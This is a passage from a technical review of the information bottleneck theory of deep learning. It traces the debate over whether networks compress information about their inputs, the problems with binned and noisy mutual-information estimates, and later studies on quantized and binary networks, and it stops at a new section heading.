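So compression, as measured here, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. It was already clear in 2017 that compression isn't sufficient, because the networks trained on 5% of the inputs compressed away information about the label. The table does not rule out that compression helps, because its cells also differ in architecture and amount of data, and something can help without being necessary or sufficient. But compression was the theory's explanation for why deep networks generalize, and such an explanation should cover the ReLU networks people actually use.

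One objection is that a network has to ignore any pure noise in its input to generalize, which sounds like compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, to which the teacher gave a weight of zero, and calculated how much information a linear student's hidden layer carried about each group. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Information about the relevant inputs rose strongly over the same period, and the total did not fall.

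This result supports the theory's intuition that networks discard irrelevant detail, but it counts against the theory's account of training, because the network discarded that detail while fitting the data rather than in a separate phase. I(X;T), the quantity on the horizontal axis of the information plane, did not reveal this. Detecting it requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant and measuring the network's information about them separately, which is possible with an artificial teacher and much harder with photographs.

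### The exchange with Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv

The dispute began before the critique was published. Saxe and colleagues submitted it anonymously in autumn 2017 to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which reviews submissions publicly on a website called OpenReview. As Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that did go through both phases.

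Saxe and colleagues replied with further experiments that added the kernel density estimator and another common method, which estimates entropy from the distance between each data point and its nearest neighbours. Neither showed the two phases in ReLU networks. Lorenzen and colleagues also report that Noshad and others then built a new estimator, EDGE, applied it in 2019 to the ReLU counterexample from the critique, and saw both phases.

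Saxe and colleagues sharpened their critique between versions. They wrote in the 2017 submission that their results "complicate" the bottleneck theory, and in the 2019 journal version that the results put its generality in doubt.

In *The Information Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, Tishby (2018) listed the objection that compression comes from saturation and doesn't occur with ReLU, and marked it "WRONG!" As evidence, he showed information planes for ReLU networks trained on MNIST. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. One plot showed a single network and another showed the average of 15.

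He conceded more in his other replies, agreeing that estimating the information requires finite precision or quantization, and that good generalization is possible without apparent compression in the layers. He called the claim that layers are invertible misleading, because a layer might be an invertible function of its input in principle and still lose information once one allows for a little noise. He compared this to physics, where entropy increases even though the laws that govern individual particles are reversible.

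The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a photograph recoverable only from the sixteenth decimal place of a neuron's output is lost for most purposes. But in physics, the coarse description reflects what people can measure or control. In a neural network, the next layer receives the unrounded outputs, so anyone who uses 30 bins has to show that this resolution is right for what that layer does with the outputs. According to Tishby's slides, the binning used "the actual known resolution". This is hard to reconcile with the hardware, since a single-precision number can take about 4 billion values. When Saxe and colleagues binned at full machine precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

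Tishby conceded that networks trained without gradient noise can generalize given unlimited time, but argued that noise makes learning faster and reduces the amount of data needed. This differs from the 2017 claim, and it doesn't explain why the full-batch tanh networks compressed about as much as the noisy ones in an ordinary training run. Earlier in 2018, the abstract of an invited physics talk, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, had still credited noisy gradients with bringing networks to the optimal trade-off.

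### Bins that adapt to each layer

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said the ReLU measurement was at fault, and *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found a weakness in it. The largest output of a ReLU layer can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. If one binning range has to cover all of them, every output of some layers falls into the lowest bin at some epochs.

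They therefore chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct output values. They also adapted the kernel density method, scaling the added noise to the largest output in the layer. With the new bins, multiplying all of a layer's outputs by 10 doesn't change the binned estimate, which removes the artificial rise in the one-neuron ReLU model. The new bins would also mostly remove the fall for tanh, because the estimate depends only on the order of the outputs, at least until the weights are so large that the computer rounds different outputs to the same number.

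A ReLU version of almost the same network, trained on the 2017 task from 50 random initializations, gave varied results. In some runs the hidden layers compressed first and fitted afterwards. In others they only fitted, and in others still I(X;T) hardly changed. Averaged over all 50 runs, the rises and falls in I(X;T) mostly cancelled. Tanh networks still compressed the most, but networks using three functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and a shifted version of softplus) also compressed on average.

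So saturation is not the only source of compression, and the critique went too far to the extent that it suggested otherwise. But these results give little support to the two phases of 2017 as a general law, since the phases can occur in reverse order or both be missing, depending on the initial weights. This variation is also a reason for caution about averaged plots. The tanh networks of 2017 were similar enough to average, but the average for ReLU networks doesn't resemble any individual network.

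Chelombiev and colleagues also tried L2 regularization, a standard way to prevent overfitting by penalizing large weights. It made the ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, around when they would otherwise have begun to overfit, and their test accuracy kept improving. Because the adaptive bins ignore overall scale, this compression can't simply reflect smaller outputs. The result is some of the best evidence for a connection between compression and generalization. But the penalty changes the weights in many ways, and it may improve generalization and cause compression separately.

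A more direct comparison was less favourable to the theory. They scored each network by how far I(X;T) had fallen from its maximum, and compared the scores with accuracy. Compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either across initializations or across activation functions, but compression in the final layer did. In his 2018 slides, Tishby stated that the information in the last hidden layer determines how many examples a network needs, but the correlation here was in the output layer, which holds the network's predictions. A network that classifies confidently and correctly sends all the inputs of a class to nearly the same output, so almost any theory would predict some correlation there.

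Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived their estimators rigorously, that the compression score was ad hoc, and that their networks were very small.

### Larger networks with a known formula

Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), used a different method for large networks, the replica formula from statistical physics. It gives the entropy of each layer in the limit of very wide networks. The formula needs no samples or bins, but it requires the weight matrices to be random in a particular sense and independent of each other, a property that training normally destroys.

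To preserve it, they wrote each weight matrix as a product W = USV, where U and V are random rotations and S is a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks each direction. Only S changed during training, so a layer with n inputs and n outputs had n adjustable numbers instead of n². Despite this serious restriction, networks built this way could still learn MNIST. They also assumed very small noise, with variance 0.00001, on each neuron's weighted sum. As in the critique, they included this noise only in the calculation.

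Before any training, they varied the size of the random weights in networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. With a simplified tanh, which is flat below −1 and above 1 and straight in between, entropy rose and then fell as the weights grew. With linear and ReLU activations, it only rose. This matches the one-neuron result, but in a large network and without bins, so the effect of saturation is not an artifact of binning. Entropy rose half as fast in the ReLU layers as in the linear ones, consistent with the half-bit per doubling in the one-neuron model.

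The comparison also showed that the two estimators Saxe and colleagues had added during the OpenReview exchange tended to overestimate the entropy when given 1,000 samples from these wide layers. For ReLU, their estimates rose as steeply as for a linear network, about twice the correct rate. The networks in the critique mostly had far narrower layers, so the error there may have been small. Still, the estimators are poorly suited to ruling out a fall for ReLU because they can exaggerate the rise.

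Then they trained a linear student. As in the critique, its information about the input rose throughout training, and it generalized well. For the nonlinear test, they generated 500-dimensional inputs from a hidden code of 100 numbers, plus a little noise. The label was the sign of the first number in the code, so the other 99 were irrelevant to it. One network alternated linear and ReLU layers, and the other alternated linear layers with the simplified tanh. Both reached over 99% accuracy on new data, and in both, I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer for most of training, sometimes after a brief rise.

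So a fairly wide ReLU network can compress under a third kind of measurement. The data may explain this. In the critique's linear experiments, the input varied equally in every direction. Saxe and colleagues noted that real tasks might differ, but had not investigated this. Gabrié and colleagues' inputs varied mostly along 100 of their 500 dimensions, and almost all of that variation was irrelevant, so the network had a lot of strong signal to shrink. Neither group tested this explanation directly, and the restricted weights could also have contributed.

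Gabrié and colleagues did not find more compression in deeper layers or a clear link between compression and generalization. In one network, two layers showed no compression at first, yet accuracy on new data did not lag behind accuracy on the training data during that time.

Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies up to 2020 that looked for a compression phase, including the original experiment and the critique. Six observed one, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that did not was by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alex Alemi, who studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many of the information quantities have exact formulas. That paper is a chapter of Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), where he still maintained that stochastic gradient descent works in two phases and that compression brings the layers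 to the bottleneck curve.

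## What the binned estimate measured

Many of these studies tried to measure the true I(X;T), which in an ordinary tanh network has the same value in every layer and at every epoch. Such a network therefore never compresses its input in the literal sense. The rises and falls in the plots came from the bins, or the hypothetical noise, that researchers used to get a finite and changing number. They did reflect a real change in the network, because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together during training.

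### Why a tanh network cannot compress

The 2017 task has 4,096 possible inputs. A neuron first computes a weighted sum, and two inputs x and x′ get the same sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0, where w is the list of the neuron's weights. The weights that satisfy this equation have zero volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line has zero area. There are about 8.4 million pairs of inputs, but the weights that satisfy the equation for at least one pair still have zero volume in total, so weights picked at random will give every input a different sum. The tanh function is strictly increasing, so it turns different sums into different outputs. Even a single neuron therefore gives a different output for every input, and the same argument applies at the next layer.

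Since T determines X, I(X;T) equals H(X), which is 12 bits, in every layer for almost all weights. I(T;Y) likewise equals I(X;Y), about 0.99 bits. All the layers therefore stay at the same point in the true information plane throughout training. This also undercuts the diffusion argument, in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected the random walk of the weights to maximize H(X|T), because H(X|T) is zero in this network for almost all weights.

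Rounding in computer arithmetic creates a small exception. In single precision, the tanh of any number above about 9 comes out as exactly 1, so strongly saturated neurons can give the same output for different inputs. When Saxe and colleagues binned at full machine precision, they saw the information fall in the last and smallest tanh layers, near the very end of training.

If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite. The one-neuron model from the activation-function critique shows why. With a weight of 1, its output carried 4.88 bits about the input when sorted into 30 bins. It carries about 8.2 bits with 300 bins and about 11.5 with 3,000. Every further tenfold increase in bins adds another 3.3 bits, because each extra decimal place of the output narrows down the input. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, a deterministic network can store everything about X in arbitrarily fine variations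 of T, even in a layer with few neurons.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if the input's distribution has a continuous part, I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights in networks that use tanh, the S-shaped sigmoid or leaky ReLU. (Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with 0.) Their theorem also covers layers with more neurons than the input has dimensions, which a simpler argument in the critique did not.

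Plain ReLU is different because it turns every negative sum into 0. Two inputs that set every neuron in a layer to 0 have identical activations from that layer on, so a ReLU network can literally lose information.

### How the bin width shapes the curve

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, remeasured the 2017 network with several bin widths. They used nats, which are based on natural logarithms; 12 bits is about 8.3 nats. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimates for all five hidden layers stayed near 8.3 nats in almost every epoch. Wider bins gave lower curves with very different shapes. The estimate for the last hidden layer, which has three neurons, fell toward the end of training at every width they showed.

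The bins used in 2017 were about 0.067 wide. A binned estimate approaches the true mutual information as the bins shrink, so the flat line at 8.3 nats is correct and the movement in the other curves is estimation error.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the problem with 512 data points in four equal classes. Each point has its own output in a layer, and the outputs of each class form a cluster. If every cluster fits inside one bin and no two clusters share a bin, the estimate of I(X;T) is 2 bits, the entropy of the label, as if the network had discarded everything else about the input. With bins so wide that nearly all the points share one, the estimate is close to zero, and with bins narrow enough to separate all the points, it is 9 bits.

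The mathematics of the bottleneck still holds, because it applies however T is defined. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's calculation was correct for the binned T, but their claims were about the T that the network passes from layer to layer.

### An objective without a slope

The same degeneracy makes the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), useless for training a deterministic network directly. Amjad and Geiger point out that the objective is infinite for almost all weights when the inputs are continuous and the activation functions are those in their theorem. For discrete inputs or a finite training set, it is finite but piecewise constant.

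For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can have an output that is 0 up to some point a, rises in a straight line to 1 at a + 1, and stays there. If the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, then at a = 1.2 the outputs are 0, 0.8, 1 and 1, which give 1.5 bits of information about the input. At a = 1.7 the outputs are 0, 0.3, 1 and 1, which also give 1.5 bits. The information can change only when a is a whole number, where inputs start or stop sharing an output. Everywhere else its slope with respect to a is zero, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust a.

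Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that ordinary training optimizes this objective implicitly, and did not propose training on it directly. But it is hard to see how training could gradually approach the minimum of a function that is flat or infinite around almost every setting of the weights.

Amjad and Geiger also object to the invariance of mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already conceded that mutual information does not measure how easy information is to extract. The information bottleneck objective has the same problem, so a network that interleaves the two classes can score as well as one that sends them to opposite sides of a threshold. The objective also does not account for robustness to small disturbances of the input. In one example, two networks get the same score, although one leaves a wide gap between the classes and the other leaves almost none.

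Researchers had by then trained good classifiers on variants of the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger argue that these classifiers worked because of the changes that made the objective usable, such as adding noise to the network, including the final decision rule, or replacing the mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. They suggest that it may be better to design penalties that directly encourage the desired properties.

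### Noise inside the network

Adding noise makes I(X;T) finite, but the result depends on where the noise is added. Saxe and colleagues added it only when calculating the information, and they acknowledged that the data processing inequality then no longer applies from one measured layer to the next. Suppose a standard normal input passes through a weight of 0.1 and then a weight of 10, and the calculation adds noise of variance 1 to each layer's output. By the formula for linear networks, the measured information about the input rises from 0.007 bits at the first layer to 0.5 bits at the second, because the second layer receives the first layer's output without the noise. If it received the noisy output instead, it too would carry about 0.007 bits.

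Binned estimates can also violate the inequality. Geiger cites a network with 2 neurons in its third hidden layer and 12 in its fourth. The binned I(X;T) was lower in the third layer than in the fourth throughout training, because 2 neurons have far fewer possible combinations of bins than 12. The hidden layers of the 2017 network narrowed from 10 neurons to 3, which may partly explain why its deeper layers seemed to carry less information about the input.

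Goldfeld and colleagues therefore made the noise part of the network. Each hidden layer computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_(ℓ−1)) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the layer's usual function and Z_ℓ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every neuron. The network trains with this noise, and each layer receives the noisy output of the one before. I(X;T) is now finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality. A difference that the noise drowns out is lost to all later layers, so the measured information describes what the network can actually use. They made the noise equally strong in every direction so that it would resemble equal-sized bins and help to explain the earlier binned results.

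Studying noisy networks helps us understand ordinary ones only if the two behave alike. To check this, the researchers trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST at different noise levels, eight times at each level, and counted the errors on 10,000 validation images. They also tried dropout, a common method that randomly switches off neurons during training.

| Training condition | Errors (mean ± standard deviation) |
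|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout | 39 ± 3.9 |

They switched the noise off for the test, so the table shows how training with noise affects the finished network. Noise up to σ = 0.1 made practically no difference. The networks with little noise also represented the images much as the noiseless one did, as measured by the angle between their activation patterns. The match was weaker in the middle layers than in the first and last.

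### The cost of an accurate estimate

They still had to estimate I(X;T), which is the entropy of T minus its average entropy once X is known. For the first term, they ran all the inputs through the network and recorded a layer's outputs just before adding that layer's noise. Because they knew the distribution of the noise, they could approximate the distribution of T by a mixture of identical bell curves, one centred on each recorded output. For the second term, they ran each input through many times, with new noise in the earlier layers, and built a mixture from those outputs. They then estimated the entropy of each mixture by random sampling.

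For a layer of d neurons with outputs limited to the range from −1 to 1, they proved that with n samples the expected error is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n),

where c is a constant. The error shrinks as n grows, but the bound rises exponentially with the number of neurons. This is a property of the problem, since every good estimator needs exponentially many samples in d. So the method is practical only for narrow layers.

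Even for the small 2017 network, the bound required 4 billion samples to bring the error down to 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of their plots. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results. The bound covers the worst possible distribution, so 4 million may well have been enough. But they warn in an appendix that estimates can agree with one another and still be far from the true value, so the check is not conclusive.

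### One neuron and four inputs

A minimal example makes the link between information and geometry visible. A single noisy tanh neuron receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3. The first three have the label −1, and the last has the label 1. The neuron's output is T = tanh(wX + b) + Z, with σ = 0.01, and gradient descent adjusts w and b. Goldfeld and colleagues found that b stays near −2.3w, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between the inputs 1 and 3, where the classes divide. Holding b at exactly −2.3w and treating the inputs as equally likely gives these values as w grows:

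| Weight w | Outputs before noise, for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.99, −0.93, −0.57, 0.34 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.51 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.97 | 0.81 |

At first all four outputs are the same. They quickly move far enough apart that the noise doesn't matter, so T identifies the input and carries 2 bits of information about it. As w grows further, the outputs for −3 and −1 both approach the lower limit of tanh and merge. Later the output for 1 merges with them. In Goldfeld and colleagues' run, the information dipped at these two mergers, at around 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. It ends at 0.81 bits, the entropy of a label that is −1 three times out of four. Without noise, the information would be 2 bits in every row except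 the first.

I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters distinguishable through the noise, so it depends on σ as well as on the network. With much stronger noise, the three points of the larger class are indistinguishable at every weight, so I(X;T) only rises as the two classes separate. The points still cluster as before, but I(X;T) shows no compression.

### Clusters in larger networks

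They next trained a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network with σ = 0.005. It reached 97% test accuracy, and I(X;T) in the deeper layers rose and then fell during a long stretch of training. So a network can have a literal compression phase if the network itself is noisy.

The fifth hidden layer has three neurons, so one can plot its outputs as points in a cube. The information rose early in training as the points spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 they began to cluster, and the information dropped. It dropped further as the saturating neurons pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube. The distances between pairs of points confirmed the pattern. From the third layer on, points with the same label ended up tightly packed.

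They also computed the binned entropy of this network, using bins 0.05 wide, ten times σ. The binned entropy differed in value from I(X;T) but rose and fell at about the same times. This is the main evidence for their view that binned entropy was tracking how tightly the inputs clustered, both in the 2017 experiments and in the critique. It can track clustering with or without noise in the network.

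Binned entropy is computed without labels, so a fall in it does not show which inputs have moved together. Goldfeld and colleagues established from the plots and the distances that the clusters consist mostly of inputs from the same class. In the 2017 runs with plenty of data, the high estimates of I(T;Y) also suggest this, because a bin that mixed the classes would have lowered them.

In wide layers, binned entropy stops working even as a measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues applied it to a noiseless MNIST network trained with dropout, using two bins per neuron, one for negative and one for positive outputs. The result stayed at about 9.21 nats in all layers throughout training. That is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images, so practically every image had its own combination of bins. The third layer has 128 neurons, which allows 2¹²⁸ combinations.

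Even so, the network was clustering its inputs. The binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer fell over the 128 epochs. In the two fully connected layers, images of the same digit were already clearly closer together than images of different digits after one epoch. The two convolutional layers hardly separated the digits, perhaps because no neuron in those layers receives the whole image.

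### Compression without saturation

If clustering is what lowers the information, then preventing clusters should prevent compression. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the noisy tanh network and followed each gradient step with a correction,

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant. The correction pulls the rows of W toward unit length and right angles to one another. This keeps the weights from growing, so most of the neurons did not saturate. The points formed no tight clusters, and apart from some small early fluctuations the compression disappeared. Accuracy on test data was 98%, compared with 97% before.

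The loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200 in the unconstrained network and kept rising while layers 4 and 5 compressed, but it did not rise in the constrained network. This is another example of good generalization without compression, and a cleaner one than the comparison between tanh and ReLU, because the activation function and the task stayed the same. It doesn't show that compression does harm, since limiting the weights could have helped for reasons unrelated to clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude only that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

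The experiment supports the critique in that saturation caused the compression in this network. But compression does not require an activation function that saturates at both ends, contrary to the simplest reading of the critique. A linear version of the network, with σ = 0.01, also compressed, though it reached only 89% accuracy. It formed several clusters and projected its inputs into fewer dimensions, which brought some of them closer together.

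Their leaky-ReLU example shows how this can happen with a nonlinear function that never saturates. Two neurons in sequence both multiply negative sums by one tenth. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, with one label for 1 to 4 and another for 5 to 8. The first neuron learns a negative weight and a bias that make the sums negative for inputs 5 to 8, so the differences between them shrink tenfold. The second neuron reverses the order and does the same to inputs 1 to 4. The noise stays the same size, so the outputs within each group merge and the information falls.

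Goldfeld and colleagues chose the starting weights to make the effect easy to see, so the example shows that compression can happen without saturation but doesn't show that this is common. The noisy ReLU versions of the 2017 network hardly compressed, in line with the ReLU replication. Some points clustered at zero while others spread out along the positive axis, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

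Any process that brings outputs closer together relative to the noise therefore lowers the information. Saturation is one such process, and it is strong in small tanh networks. The choice of noise remains a weakness of the whole approach. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled σ from 0.005 to 0.01 in the tanh network, the neurons still saturated, the points still clustered, and accuracy was again 97%, but there was only very mild compression. So two noisy networks can perform equally well and cluster similarly, while only one has a clear compression phase.

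### Clustering or shrinking

Geiger accepts most of this account but thinks it singles out clustering too quickly. With fixed bins or fixed noise, the estimate also falls if all the outputs shrink toward one point without forming clusters. He calls both effects geometric compression. Which effect a plot shows depends on the network and the estimator. Saturating activation functions encourage clusters, while a penalty on large weights tends to shrink the outputs. Clustering, but not shrinking, can explain the compression that Chelombiev and colleagues saw with their adaptive noise.

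Information planes made with different estimators are therefore not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. Two studies that disagree about whether ReLU networks compress may both be right about the geometry they measured. A fair number of the published disagreements about the compression phase probably arise this way.

The vertical axis is better defined, because I(T;Y) can never exceed the entropy of the label and is therefore always finite for a classifier. But estimates of it can still be poor. Geiger cites an MNIST network with 96.9% accuracy whose last layer carried about 1 bit about the digit, according to a kernel density estimate. With ten equally likely digits, the layer must carry at least 3.0 of the possible 3.3 bits to reach that accuracy.

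Geiger doubts that geometric compression explains generalization any better than compression in bits did, since the network with orthonormal weights did well without tight clusters. He still thinks the information plane is useful for summarizing a layer's geometry in two numbers per epoch, as long as the reader keeps the estimator in mind. He also points out that I(X;T) is finite without added noise when each neuron can take only a few values, and that in such networks a falling curve can mean the layer has actually lost information about the input.

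## Binary and quantized networks

If each neuron in a layer can take only finitely many values, I(X;T) is finite without added noise. As in the 2017 calculation, it equals H(T), the entropy of the layer's output. With d neurons that each have m possible values, H(T) is at most d log₂ m bits, which is 10 bits for ten binary neurons and 80 bits for ten neurons with 256 values each. One calculates H(T) by counting how often each pattern of outputs occurs.

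A quantized network passes its rounded activations to the next layer, whereas the 2017 experiments rounded activations only to measure information. If two inputs produce the same pattern of activations in one layer of a quantized network, no later layer can distinguish them. Measuring information therefore doesn't require choosing a bin width, the data processing inequality holds from layer to layer, and a fall in H(T) is a real loss of information about the input.

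Binary and quantized networks are hard to train with ordinary gradient descent because a neuron that jumps between fixed values has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the weights. The usual solution is to compute the network's output with the rounded values but calculate the gradients as if the neuron had a simple sloping function. This affects which weights the network learns but not the information count, which depends only on the rounded values.

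### Exact counts on the 12-bit task

Lorenzen and colleagues used this approach to settle the dispute between the 2017 experiment and its critics. They trained 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks on the original 12-bit task for 8,000 epochs, and rounded each neuron's output to one of 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) between the smallest and largest outputs of its layer. The rounding had little effect on accuracy. Since they counted the patterns for all 4,096 inputs, the values of I(X;T) are exact.

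The output layer compressed with both activation functions. The hidden layers differed, and the precision mattered:

| Precision | Tanh hidden layers | ReLU hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | Almost no information lost between layers | Almost no information lost between layers |
| 8 bits | Compression in the last hidden layer only | No compression |
| 4 bits | More layers lose information, much as in the 2017 plots | No compression, much as in the critique's plots |

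So both the compression in a tanh network and its absence in a ReLU network can be real. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the 2017 results were not artifacts of binning, but that is too generous, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported compression throughout the network. In the 8-bit tanh networks, I(X;T) stayed almost constant in every hidden layer except the last, and even there a small early compression interrupted the fitting phase.

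The 4-bit networks look more like the original experiment, but they fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues took this as a sign that binning had discarded information the original networks were using. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2017 measurement, because 4 bits give 16 values per neuron, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins. It still shows that a network's performance can depend on differences that rounding to 4 bits removes.

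The researchers also trained 8-bit ReLU networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. These compressed slightly at around 1,500 epochs, so ReLU doesn't rule out compression in a quantized network. But the two-neuron layer limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks with four hidden layers of ten neurons, or with convolutional layers, reached about 95% or more, but their hidden layers lost almost no information because nearly every image still had its own pattern of activations. The information plane was therefore of little use for studying these more accurate networks, even though the measurements were exact.

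### How many samples counting needs

Photograph datasets, unlike the 12-bit task, contain only a sample of the possible inputs. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats each pattern's observed frequency as its true probability.

Estimating a layer's entropy from the frequencies of its activation patterns works badly when the possible patterns far outnumber the samples. A layer of d binary neurons has 2ᵈ possible patterns, but N samples can show at most N of them, so the estimate can never exceed log₂ N bits. For example, if a layer has 20 neurons that behave like independent fair coins, its entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate from 10,000 samples is at most 13.3 bits. If training then reduced the true entropy to 16 bits, the estimate would barely change.

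Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how quickly the error shrinks. For k possible patterns and n samples, the worst-case mean squared error of the plug-in estimate is of the order

(k/n)² + (log k)²/n.

The first term comes from bias, since the estimate is too low on average, and the second from random variation. The plug-in estimate is as good as any other, up to a constant factor, only if n is at least of order k²/(log k)². If n is below order k, its worst-case error doesn't go to zero even as n and k grow together. A better estimator helps only to a limited extent, because even the best possible one needs on the order of k/log k samples.

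Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, turned the condition on k²/(log k)² into limits on layer width. About 800 samples are enough for 7 binary neurons, and 10,000 for 10. With base-2 logarithms, the expression equals about 334 for 7 neurons, 1,024 for 8 and 10,500 for 10, which agrees with both limits. They also tested the entropy estimate on artificial data with known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate began to fall short at 7 or 8 binary variables and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

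These limits are rules of thumb, because the theorem leaves out constant factors. With natural logarithms, which Wu and Yang use, the same expression would give a minimum of about 21,800 samples for 10 neurons. The plug-in estimate can still be useful even when it is worse than the best estimator. If all patterns are equally likely and n is large compared with k, it falls short by roughly (k − 1)/(2n) nats, which is only about 0.1 bits at either of the two limits. For a somewhat wider layer, the error could still be small compared with a fall of several bits.

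The limits cast doubt on some earlier work. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose weights and activations were −1 or +1. On the 12-bit task they found no separate compression phase. On MNIST, I(X;T) fell from the start, while the network was still learning the labels. Nothnagel and Geiger point out, however, that each 20-neuron layer of the MNIST network had about a million possible patterns, while the estimate used at most 60,000 images. The fall is probably real, because the plug-in estimate tends to be too low and the true starting value was likely even higher, but its size is much less certain.

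Raj and colleagues also measured the gradients, which doesn't require an entropy estimate. The networks never switched from a regime dominated by the mean gradient to one dominated by noise. On MNIST, the variance of the gradients fell together with their mean. This is further evidence against the claim that a diffusion phase causes compression.

Nothnagel and Geiger make the same objection to the quantized MNIST networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. Eight neurons with 8 bits each have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, and by the rule above a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ images. The objection doesn't affect the results on the 12-bit task, where the count covered every input.

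### A study of 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained binary networks and mainly measured layers within their limits. They ran each of 125 experiments three times, giving 375 networks. Besides the 12-bit task and MNIST, they used FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects in ten classes. Only the activations of the fully connected hidden layers were binary. The weights and any convolutional layers kept full precision.

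For each layer they calculated a compression factor,

ρ = (I_max − I_end) / I_max,

where I_max is the highest estimate of I(X;T) during training and I_end is its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. If the estimate peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6, ρ is 25%. All the experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority ρ was at least 25%.

Compression is therefore common in networks of this kind, but a positive factor does not establish the compression phase described in 2017, because the factor is positive whenever the information ends below its peak, regardless of when it fell. In the three information planes that Nothnagel and Geiger chose to show, the estimate was highest in the first epoch, so compression did not follow a rise in I(X;T). They think this is because small random initial weights give binary neurons random outputs, so a layer begins with many different output patterns.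 In a tanh network, by contrast, small initial weights make the first binned estimate low.

Growing weights cannot compress a binary layer by pushing its neurons further into saturation, as they do in the one-neuron tanh model, because multiplying all of a binary neuron's weights and its threshold by ten leaves its output unchanged. Compression in a binary layer must instead come from a change in which inputs its neurons separate.

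The networks also differed in how they compressed:

- **MNIST.** In a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell sharply within the first hundred epochs. It ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit, out of 1,024 possible ones. Accuracy was 96.8%, so nearly all the remaining information must have been about the label. This is very close to the minimal sufficient statistic that the bottleneck theory predicts.
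- **FashionMNIST.** In a small network with 83.0% accuracy, the last hidden layer compressed for a while, but its information then rose again to the level of the layer before it. Since the last layer is a function of the previous one, equal entropies mean that it only relabels the patterns it receives. It had become redundant. The compression factor was still positive.
- **CIFAR-10.** A network based on LeNet5, a small convolutional design, compressed before it fitted. I(X;T) dropped early, and I(T;Y) may have started to rise only after the drop had ended. Accuracy was a mediocre 53.3%. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the early loss of information may be connected with the poor result, but they did not test this.

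In many of the experiments, Nothnagel and Geiger varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. They tested ten strengths and no weight decay. More weight decay could make the networks compress more, an effect that was clear on the 12-bit task and CIFAR-10 but weaker on MNIST and FashionMNIST. In the MNIST network that collapsed to about ten patterns, the last layer instead kept more information under stronger weight decay, and accuracy fell. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

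### Did the compressed networks generalize better?

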